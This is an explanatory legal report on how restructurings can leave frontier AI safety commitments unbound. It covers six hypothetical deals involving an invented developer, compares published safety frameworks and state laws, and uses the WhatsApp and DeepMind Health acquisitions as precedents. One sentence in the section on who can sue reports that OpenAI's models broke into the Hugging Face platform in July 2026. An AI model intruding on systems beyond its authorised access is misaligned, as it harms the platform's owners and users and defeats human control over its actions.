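# Successor, affiliate and anti-avoidance clauses for AI safety commitments

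## How a change in corporate structure can leave a safety commitment behind

Successor, affiliate and anti-avoidance clauses are legal terms that keep a duty in force when the company that owes it is restructured. A successor clause passes the duty to whoever takes over the company's business. An affiliate clause extends it to companies under the same control, and an anti-avoidance clause covers arrangements that comply with the wording of the duty but defeat its purpose. Lenders, tax authorities and industry regulators have relied on such clauses for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test, secure, release or halt a model. When these developers merge, sell assets, split up or go bankrupt, their work can continue in a company that made no such promises.

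### Companies, contracts and what can move

A company is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. Its shareholders own shares in it, not its property. American law also treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate legal persons, each with its own rights and obligations, even if the parent holds every share. Courts disregard this separation only in unusual cases, such as fraud.

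A contract normally binds only those who made it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002). Waffle House, a restaurant chain, required its employees to sign an agreement to resolve employment disputes through binding arbitration, a private alternative to court. After it fired an employee, Eric Baker, who had had a seizure, it was sued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Waffle House argued that the arbitration agreement applied to the agency. The Court disagreed, partly because a statute let the agency choose its own forum and partly because the agency had not signed the agreement. It "goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty", the Court wrote, as quoted in the State Bar of Michigan's journal. The agency was not bound even though it was seeking back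 pay that would have gone directly to Baker, who had signed. A company that buys a business is in a similar position with respect to the seller's contracts, although the law makes exceptions for some buyers.

How much a buyer takes on depends on the form of the deal. The New York State Bar Association's guide *Acquisitions* (2020) lists three forms: buying a company's shares, buying its business and assets, and merging with it.

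In a share sale, the company's owners change, but the same legal person still holds the assets, owes the debts and is party to the contracts. Its staff keep the same employer, as the American law firm Heritage Law points out. The buyer therefore gets a company with all its liabilities, including undiscovered ones.

In an asset sale, the buyer can choose what to take from the company. According to Carta's *Asset sale vs. stock sale*, buyers typically disclaim the seller's liabilities, and the selling company may either dissolve or continue with whatever is left. Employees' agreements with the seller typically end, and the buyer hires them anew. Contracts can be transferred, but Cooley GO's *Selling Your Company* warns that this often requires the other party's consent, since that party will be dealing with a new company. The consent requirement protects a counterparty from an unwanted partner,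 but it is little use to one that wants the buyer bound, because a buyer that doesn't want the contract can leave it with the seller.

When two companies merge, the surviving company automatically holds all the assets and liabilities of both, by operation of law, according to a chapter from PLI, an American training institute for lawyers.

Shares, assets, contracts and staff can each change hands separately. This is convenient for commerce, but it also means that one company can end up bound by a safety commitment while another has the model.

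### What a safety framework contains

Developers usually set out their safety commitments in a published document called a safety framework. In May 2024 sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each agreed to publish one when they signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below those thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It is often doubtful whether a framework legally binds the company that publishes it.

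Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs a new assessment if its new abilities could materially undermine the earlier finding that the risk was acceptable. OpenAI makes a similar promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). If the risk that remains after mitigation is above acceptable levels, the company will not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk.

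Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contain a commitment to secure model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that a developer can rely on other safeguards, such as monitoring users or training the model to refuse dangerous requests, only while it keeps control of the weights. However, the commitments mostly concern theft. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". On an ordinary reading, this wording does not cover a sale that the company's own board approves, because that transfer is authorised.

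Promises to halt are less common and more conditional. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next capability level. The firm promise to delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is narrower. It applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic made this change by rewriting a policy it describes as voluntary, and did not need to restructure the company.

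Halting work is expensive when the halt takes effect. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company paused some training and evaluation work, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

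Reporting duties help outsiders check whether a developer is keeping its other commitments. Anthropic promises a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. California requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of such models, by default every three months. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

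Each of these duties needs a legal person to perform it. OpenAI is unusually explicit about who that is. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. A new subsidiary or an outside buyer would have no role until someone rewrote that allocation.

### Developer A and six restructurings

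This report uses an invented company, Developer A, to compare the legal devices on the same facts. A has trained a frontier model. A owns the weights and code, employs the researchers and controls the computers. It has also signed a contract with an outside body, promising to test every new model before release and giving the body the power to halt a release. The contract names only A and does not mention mergers, sales or related companies.

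The nearest real arrangement is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the head of the OpenAI group. It records that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay. This committee is inside the group, whereas A has given the halting power to an outsider. The memorandum's terms apply only to its parties, as do those of A's contract. However, the nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI's business, and A's contract has no such term.

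A now goes through one of six restructurings. In each, assume that nobody transfers the contract.

| Move | What changes hands | What stays with A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reverse triangular merger | All of A's shares, to a buyer | Weights, code, staff, contract |
| 2. Asset sale | Weights and code, to a new company | Contract, sale price, staff who do not leave |
| 3. Joint venture | The use of A's staff and compute, to a venture that trains the next model | Existing models, contract, 49% of the venture |
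| 4. Licence and hiring | Permission to use the model, and 80% of the researchers, to a rival | Ownership of the model, contract, the other researchers |
| 5. Separation and later merger | Assets, to a subsidiary; the subsidiary's shares, to investors; nine months later the subsidiary merges with a third company | Contract, and anything A did not put into the subsidiary |
| 6. Bankruptcy auction | Models, to the winning bidder | Contract, debts, and the proceeds, which go towards paying creditors |

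A company can make any of the six changes for reasons unrelated to safety. Tax is often a main reason for choosing one form of deal over another, according to NYSBA, and IBFD's *A Guide to Mergers and Acquisitions* notes that regulation is another. A clause that treated every restructuring as an escape from the commitment would therefore interfere with many ordinary transactions.

In Move 1, the buyer sets up an empty subsidiary, which merges into A. A's shareholders receive money or shares in the buyer, the subsidiary disappears, and A continues as the same legal person with the buyer as its only owner. Wolters Kluwer's *Acquisitions based on method of acquisition* gives two reasons for this structure: it keeps A's liabilities out of the buyer's company, and it preserves any licences and contracts that A could not transfer. Wyrick's *Mechanics and Advantages of Reverse Triangular Mergers*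 adds that customers keep dealing with a brand they know. A's contract with the outside body also stays with A, but the buyer, which now chooses A's directors, has not signed it.

After Move 2, A is still bound by its promise to test models but no longer has any. A might sell because it needs cash or wants to leave the business, and the buyer might prefer assets to shares because it fears lawsuits it cannot foresee. Moving a business piece by piece is normally a large and complicated job, which discourages some buyers. This is probably less of an obstacle with an AI developer, since weights and code are files that a buyer can copy quickly.

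In Move 3, A doesn't have to transfer anything it already owns. A joint venture, which is a business that two or more firms own together, owns the new model from the first day of training. A lends it people and machines and holds 49% of the shares. Frontier models are expensive to train, so developers have good reason to share the cost, and a partner that pays the larger part will usually want a majority of the shares.

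In Move 4, the rival takes a licence to use A's model, which A still owns, and hires A's researchers, who resign and sign new employment contracts one by one. The rival gets a working team at once without buying A or the model. A's investors get a licence fee, which may be the best offer available to a developer that cannot afford to train its next model. A keeps its name, its contract and a fifth of its researchers.

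Move 5 happens in two steps. A first puts its assets into a subsidiary and gives the subsidiary's shares to investors, so that A no longer owns it. Companies do this because investors may find each part easier to value or finance alone. Nine months later the subsidiary merges with a third company, and the surviving company holds both companies' assets and liabilities. The merger partner may have emerged only after the separation, or the parties may have planned both steps from the start. An outsider who sees only the public filings may be unable to tell which.

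In Move 6, A cannot pay its debts, and a bankruptcy court supervises an auction of its models to raise as much money as possible for A's creditors. The highest bidder may be a company that has never published a safety framework, and this can happen without anyone involved wanting to escape the contract.

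## Why a published safety policy usually binds neither the company nor its successor

Developer A signed a contract, but most safety commitments exist only in policies that developers publish. Suppose A had instead published its promise to test new models and said that the policy binds A and its "successors and assigns". Those words normally pass a duty on to whoever takes over the business or receives its assets, but if A never owed anyone a legal duty, there is none to pass on. A buyer also doesn't agree to a policy just because the seller's website mentions successors. Even a buyer that adopted the policy voluntarily could rewrite it, just as A could.

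### Where a safety policy falls short of a contract

Courts in England and the United States look for an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is something given in exchange for the promise. They also ask whether a reasonable person would have taken the words as legally binding.

A document addressed to the whole world can pass these tests. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a manufacturer advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used its smoke ball as directed and still caught influenza. The advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show that it was serious. Mrs Carlill used the ball, fell ill and claimed the money. The English Court of Appeal ruled in her favour, as she had done the specific thing the advertisement asked of readers.

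A safety framework does not require its readers to do anything, so it contains no offer for them to accept. A federal court in Minnesota took a similar view of an airline's privacy policy in *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2004). Northwest had given passenger records to NASA, and passengers sued, relying on the privacy policy on its website. The court treated the policy as a general statement rather than a contract, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read it.

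Customers and employees do give a developer something in return. A customer pays for access to a model under the developer's terms of service, so the framework is part of that contract only if the terms include it. Employees may have a better argument, because many American courts have enforced promises in staff handbooks on the theory that employees give their continued work in exchange. A researcher whose offer letter relied on the framework could try the same claim, although a clear disclaimer usually defeats it.

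Whether a policy shows an intention to be legally bound depends largely on its wording. Anthropic described its policy in May 2025 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic calls it a "voluntary framework" and says that the goals in its safety roadmaps are "not hard commitments". xAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, outlines procedures that the company "may utilize". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is firmer: "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards". A court could more easily read that as a promise, but it would still have to find that someone had given something in return.

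Developers also reserve the right to change their frameworks. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many American courts treat a promise as illusory, and therefore unenforceable, if the promisor can withdraw it at will. OpenAI limits its discretion in one situation, when a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards, but it must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the rival. Such limits make it easier to treat a promise as binding despite a right to amend it, but these limits help less because OpenAI can amend them too.

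### Reliance and outside beneficiaries

American courts can enforce some promises even if the promisor received nothing in return, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The promisor must have had reason to expect that someone would act on the promise, that person must have done so, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. English courts generally allow the doctrine only as a defence.

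Most members of the public have not changed their plans because of a safety framework, but an outside evaluator might have. If a developer promised an evaluator access to every new model, and the evaluator hired staff and bought equipment as a result, it would have a plausible claim. The developer would reply that nobody could reasonably rely on the framework after being warned that it might be revised. Even if the evaluator won, a court could limit the remedy to what it had spent, which would leave the model untested. The claim is also against the company that made the promise, so a buyer that made no statement to the evaluator has a simple defence.

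Although a contract cannot bind a nonparty, third-party beneficiary law lets a nonparty enforce one if the parties intended to give it that right. A published policy gives outsiders no such right because there is no underlying contract. Even where a contract exists, such as a cloud provider's agreement with a developer, a court would probably treat the public as incidental beneficiaries, who cannot sue. An evaluator's claim could succeed if the contract named the evaluator and gave it the right to enforce a testing duty. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 expressly allows this and lets the contract identify the outsider by name, class or description.

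### What the frameworks contain

The frameworks of seven developers show how little attention these documents give to restructuring.

| Developer and document | Version | Who makes the promise | Affiliates, successors or acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | "Anthropic" | None in the introduction or the main table of mitigations |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | 2, 15 April 2025 | "OpenAI", with oversight by "our Board" | None in the main text |
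| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited | None |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | 3.0 in December 2025; a 2026 edition since | "We" | None in the passages on capability thresholds |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | As of December 2025 | "We" | None in the passages on capability thresholds |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | As of December 2025 | "We" | None in the passages on capability thresholds |
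| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | As of December 2025 | "Amazon" | None in the passages on capability thresholds |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | As of December 2025 | "xAI" | None in the passages on capability thresholds |

The last five rows rely on extracts that METR compiled in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025. The extracts predate Google's 2026 edition and any other revision this year. A lawyer would not normally put a successor clause among capability thresholds, so its absence there is weak evidence that none exists. OpenAI's governance framework is better evidence, because it has sections on who is responsible and on how the document changes, and neither covers a merger, an acquisition or a new affiliate.

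xAI shows why the name matters. SpaceX bought the company in early 2026, and the name "xAI" alone does not tell a reader whether SpaceX accepts the framework as its own.

### What gives a promise force

A promise gains legal force when someone outside management has the power to enforce it. A developer can give an evaluator, a customer or an investor that power by contract, as A did.

The company can also write the promise into its charter, the founding document that limits what the company and its directors may do. Shareholders can then sue if the directors ignore it. In Move 1, the reverse triangular merger, the promise stays in A's charter, but the buyer becomes A's only shareholder and can vote to remove it. In Move 2, the asset sale, the promise stays with A while the weights go to the buyer.

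A consent order is a settlement with a government body that a court or agency turns into an order. Breaching it can lead to fines or, if a court issued it, to contempt proceedings. A public authority with its own lawyers enforces the order, and the company cannot amend it alone. OpenAI's agreement with California's Attorney General has a similar advantage because it also gives a public official a promise to enforce.

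A statute applies to everyone who fits its definitions, whether or not they agreed to it. A buyer that fits them therefore owes the duty itself, and nobody has to prove that the seller passed it on. A government can also attach penalties to a company's public promises, through the law on deception or a statute written for the purpose.

### California's duty to follow one's own framework

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The statute thus provides a duty and an enforcer, which contract law did not.

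The law's weakness is that the developer writes most of the framework's content. The law lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including thresholds, mitigations and the security of unreleased weights, but as Gluck points out, it does not prescribe particular tests. A detailed promise therefore creates more legal exposure than a vague one, which gives the company a reason to be vague. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change.

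The law covers some restructurings better than others. It applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to. Its heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates as the law defines them, exceeds $500 million. In Move 1, A is still the company that trained the model, so it must still follow its framework, although its new owner can have the framework rewritten. In Move 2, a new company that only buys the weights has not trained anything. It might become a developer by modifying the model, because the law counts the computing power used for later modifications, but that is open to argument. An established rival that bought the weights would already have duties under the law, but they would come from its own framework, not A's.

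New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, deals with ownership more directly. According to Gluck, a large developer must file a disclosure statement listing its significant owners and renew it whenever ownership is transferred. A developer that operates without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state would therefore know who had bought A, but the buyer would not have to keep A's promises.

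### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and designated it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said that its separate Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires. California's penalties therefore apply only to the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic similarly says that it addresses requirements such as California's in separate compliance documents.

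The two OpenAI texts differ in ways that matter for enforcement.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable; no express halt to development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and they are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
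| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant internal agents | Covers internal use only in some cases |
| Severity of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation of people | Outside the framework | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |

Not For Private Gain calls the governance framework a "watered-down" version of the older document. That is fair about halting development and outside testing, though less fair about the harms covered, since the newer text has a much lower threshold and includes manipulation. But the promise to halt development is probably the one a buyer or new investor would most want to drop, and OpenAI left it out of the document that California can enforce.

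Astra, the model behind OpenAI's pause in August, shows the effect. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

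Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that it should have defined in advance. OpenAI could answer that it specified them in August, when it described stronger isolation, monitoring and network controls, and that the framework doesn't say where it must do so. Both readings are arguable, but an outsider has no obvious way to get a court to decide between them. The Attorney General could rely on the governance framework, under which OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This might imply that OpenAI may not approve it otherwise, but it is a much weaker basis for a lawsuit than the word "halt".

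The older document also no longer matches the company's structure. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured into a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the Preparedness Framework still did not mention the two entities or the safety committee's power to stop a release. The framework refers to a committee of "our Board", although the company now has two boards and the committee belongs to the nonprofit's. The governance framework places the committee correctly. Even without a buyer, OpenAI's restructuring left its main voluntary safety document out of date.

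OpenAI has been revising its Preparedness Framework since the summer. On 18 August, it said it would develop the framework further, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. On 28 September, it reported in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. On 18 November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to deployment. The tracking site ConductAtlas recorded a September change to the governance framework's web page that altered only the presentation.

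### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments with President Trump covering internal controls on models, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. These commitments are slightly closer to a contract than a policy published on a company's website, because they were made to a counterparty. But there is no sign that the government gave anything in exchange or that either side expected a court to enforce them.

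An earlier set of White House commitments, from 2023, gives some idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using their disclosures through the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. These scores probably understate what companies did, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Outsiders could not check, because the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the commitments.

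### Who can sue, and for what

Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small next to the cost of delaying a frontier model, although a developer that commits many violations could owe more. New York's Attorney General can also seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, but Gluck notes that the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue. People harmed by a model therefore have to rely on other laws. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a class action against OpenAI alleged a violation of California's computer-fraud statute, according to Duball.

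A contract gives its parties more choice. Suppose A is about to release a model without running the tests it promised the outside body. Ordinary damages would help little, because they compensate for financial loss and the body has probably suffered none. The body could instead ask a court for specific performance, an order that A run the tests. Courts grant this when money is an inadequate substitute, but they are reluctant to supervise complicated work over a long period. The contract should therefore specify which tests A must run, when they are due, and who decides whether A has passed.

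An injunction against the release is easier to supervise, because the court only has to check whether A has released the model. Once A publishes the weights, no order can retrieve every copy, so the body would need a temporary injunction before trial. To get one, it would normally have to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. A contract can help by requiring notice before each release and by recording A's agreement that a breach would cause such harm, although the judge does not have to accept this.

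The parties can also agree in advance on a sum payable for each breach. American courts enforce such a clause only if the sum is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss, and otherwise strike it down as a penalty. A body that loses no money from a breach will therefore find it hard to justify a large sum. English courts are more accommodating. Since 2015 they have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in performance, and preventing the release of an untested model is plausibly such an interest.

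All of this assumes that the outside body wants to sue and can afford to, but it may run out of money or come to depend on A for access to A's models. An independent trustee could hold the contractual rights instead, with a legal duty to use them for the beneficiaries. A would have to fund the trustee in advance and give up any power to dismiss it. A private trust also needs identifiable beneficiaries, and "the public" does not qualify, so the drafters would have to name a group or create a charitable trust supervised by the Attorney General. The trustee's contract would still be with A alone. The trustee would need to learn of the sale early enough to ask a court to stop it before Move 2, because afterwards it could sue only A, which would no longer have the model.

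## What happened to WhatsApp's and DeepMind Health's promises after acquisition

WhatsApp and DeepMind Health both made public promises about personal data, and both later changed their arrangements under a larger owner. WhatsApp, a messaging company, made its promises to users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. DeepMind Health, part of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought the same year, made its promises to hospitals and patients. These two cases cannot show how often such promises fail, because the later changes made them well known, while buyers that keep their promises attract little attention. They also concern data, which raises different legal questions from model testing. They are still useful because the public record shows who objected, which laws the authorities used and what the companies had to do.

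### WhatsApp

Under its July 2012 privacy policy, WhatsApp did not share phone numbers or other personal information with other companies for marketing unless the user consented. In February 2014, Facebook announced it would buy WhatsApp for $19 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Acquisitions Don't Nullify Prior Privacy Promises* (2014). WhatsApp told its users that nothing would change for them. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company was "absolutely not going to change plans" for how WhatsApp used their data.

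In March, Jan Koum, one of WhatsApp's founders, went further. He wrote in WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight* that "Our principles will not change" and called speculation to the contrary irresponsible. He was more careful about data, writing that WhatsApp had never collected users' names, birthdays or home addresses and that "we really have no plans to change that". This wording did not rule out making such plans later.

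Facebook bought WhatsApp Inc. itself, as the buyer does in Move 1. WhatsApp Inc. was still a Delaware corporation in 2016, but Facebook could now make it rewrite its privacy policy.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Digital Democracy, had anticipated this. In March 2014 they asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, to investigate the deal. Jessica Rich, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to both companies on 10 April. She told them that WhatsApp had to keep its promises "regardless of the acquisition", and that both companies could be breaking the law if it did not. The FTC publicised her letter the same day.

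For data that WhatsApp had already collected, Rich wrote in her letter that the companies must get users' affirmative consent before any use materially inconsistent with the old promises. For data collected in future, she only recommended that they let users opt out, or at least make clear that users could stop using WhatsApp. She added that these were her own views and not necessarily the Commission's.

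On 25 August 2016, WhatsApp announced new terms under which Facebook would receive each user's phone number, the time they last used the service, a device identifier and some technical details of the phone, as Meyer (2016) reported in Fortune. Facebook could use these to suggest friends and choose advertisements. Existing users had 30 days to opt out, according to DW's *WhatsApp to share user numbers with Facebook* (2016). Even if they did, Facebook would receive their information for other purposes, such as security and fighting spam.

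WhatsApp said it wanted to let businesses contact customers, for example when a bank suspected fraud or an airline delayed a flight. It said working with Facebook would also help it measure usage and block spam. It stressed that neither company could read encrypted messages, that it would not give phone numbers to advertisers, and that users would still see no third-party banner ads. These protections were real and preserved part of what users had heard in 2014, but they did not stop Facebook from using WhatsApp data to target advertising on its own service.

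The two groups went back to the FTC four days later. EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy's *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2016) relied heavily on Rich's letter. WhatsApp had collected phone numbers from more than a billion people under the old policy and now treated silence as consent. To refuse, a user had to open a second screen and untick a box, and the first screen did not mention the transfer to Facebook. Under the letter's terms, the complaint's argument is strong for data collected under the old policy. But the FTC never brought a public case over the 2016 change. Its $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019 was for other conduct, although the new order did extend Facebook's compulsory privacy programme to WhatsApp.

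### The European and Indian proceedings

The best-known sanction was for giving the European Commission misleading information, not for the broken assurances. Facebook needed the Commission's approval to buy WhatsApp. During the 2014 review, it told the Commission twice, in the notification form and in answer to a later question, that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission found that such matching was already technically possible at the time and that Facebook staff knew this. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) treats the two answers as separate infringements of the duty to give a merger regulator correct information.

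The fine was less than one per cent of the purchase price. The maximum was about twice as high, according to Agence Europe, but the Commission gave Facebook credit for cooperating. The Commission left its approval of the merger in place because in 2014 it had also assessed the deal on the assumption that matching was possible, and had found no harm to competition. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, regretted that the Commission had not reconsidered the approval. The Commission stated that its decision was unrelated to privacy or consumer protection.

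Facebook's answers described what it could do in 2014, which the Commission could check against internal evidence. A promise about what it would do in 2016 would have been harder to prove false. An authority reviewing the purchase of an AI developer could likewise send the buyer written questions about its technical abilities and existing plans, and punish false answers. But this would not oblige the buyer to keep to plans it had described honestly.

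Other European authorities relied on data protection law, which applies to any company that handles personal data, whatever it or its predecessor promised. Britain's Information Commissioner opened an investigation within days of the 2016 announcement. In March 2018, WhatsApp signed an undertaking not to share personal data with Facebook until it could do so in line with the EU's new data protection regulation. In 2021, Ireland's regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million for failing to explain clearly how it used people's information, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. WhatsApp challenged the fine in the Irish and EU courts.

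In India, the litigation has lasted a decade. Legally India's *Decoding Privacy Policies* explains that the Delhi High Court upheld the new policy in September 2016 but told WhatsApp not to share the data it had collected from existing users before 25 September of that year. The court left WhatsApp free to share what it collected afterwards. Rich had drawn a similar line between old and new data.

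In January 2021, WhatsApp removed the choice by telling users that they must accept data sharing with Facebook, now called Meta, to keep using the app, according to Thyagarajan, in *WhatsApp tells Supreme Court it will implement CCI order*. India's competition authority ruled in November 2024 that this abused a dominant position. It fined Meta about $25.3 million and banned WhatsApp from sharing data with other Meta companies for advertising for five years, as Wolters Kluwer reported.

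An appeal tribunal upheld the penalty in November 2025 but lifted the ban. It reasoned that a blanket prohibition was unnecessary if users had a meaningful choice, according to Lokmat Times. In December it confirmed that WhatsApp had to offer that choice. The companies appealed to the Supreme Court. On 3 February 2026, the judges called the policy a "decent way" of stealing private data, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC comes down heavily on WhatsApp and Meta*. Three weeks later, the companies withdrew their request to suspend the tribunal's directions and agreed to comply by 16 March, as the Supreme Court of India's *Meta Platforms, Inc versus Competition Commission of India & Ors* (2026) records. That order left the main appeals open, including the regulator's, which seeks to restore the five-year ban.

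WhatsApp's Indian users got a choice back five years after they lost it, and only because WhatsApp was dominant in its market. A small AI developer that dropped a safety commitment after a merger would not face a claim that depends on market dominance.

### DeepMind Health

From 2015, DeepMind worked with the Royal Free London, a group of public hospitals, on an app called Streams. The app alerted doctors and nurses to patients who might have acute kidney injury. To build it, DeepMind received records covering about 1.6 million patients. The transfer caused a public controversy in 2016, when journalists reported its scale.

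DeepMind responded by assuring patients and the public that it operated autonomously from Google and that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". It also appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers, chaired by former MP Julian Huppert, who could examine the unit's work and publish their findings. The hospitals also had contracts that governed what DeepMind could do with the records.

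In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google as part of a new health division. Alphabet was already the parent of both companies, so the transfer was between affiliates and control of DeepMind did not change. A clause that applied only to a sale of the company would not have covered the transfer.

DeepMind justified the move by saying that it wanted Streams to become an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere, and that Google had the resources to build and distribute one. It added that the hospitals would still control their patients' data. Critics, including the legal scholar Julia Powles, who had studied the Royal Free agreement, replied that DeepMind had broken its promise to keep health data away from Google.

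Whether the companies kept the promise depends on how one reads it. On the literal wording, they have a good case that they did, because no public evidence shows that Google linked the records to anyone's Google account or used them in its other products. But DeepMind had offered its autonomy as a reason to trust it with the data, and for Streams that autonomy was ending. The review panel ended too, since DeepMind had designed it for a British unit rather than a global Google division. The loss of the panel is probably more serious, because Google could repeat the assurance about data, but outsiders could no longer rely on the panel to check it.

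Hospitals were in a stronger position than patients because DeepMind needed each hospital trust's consent to transfer its contract to Google. By September 2019 most trusts had agreed, but Yeovil District Hospital declined. A hospital could therefore refuse consent and block Google's role there, but it could not keep Streams under the old arrangements, because the team that ran the app was leaving DeepMind.

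Google announced in 2021 that it would shut down Streams, which the Royal Free was still using. The public assurances covered the use of data but gave the hospital no right to have the app kept running.

Regulators and courts dealt mainly with the original transfer of records. In 2017, Britain's Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law when it supplied the records to DeepMind for testing, and required the hospital group, not DeepMind, to sign an undertaking. A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024, largely because the patients' circumstances differed too much for them to sue as one group. No court decided whether the move to Google was consistent with what DeepMind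 had said in 2016.

### Deception law and the acquirer

Rich's letter rested on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the practice actually misled anyone. It presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety matter to consumers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

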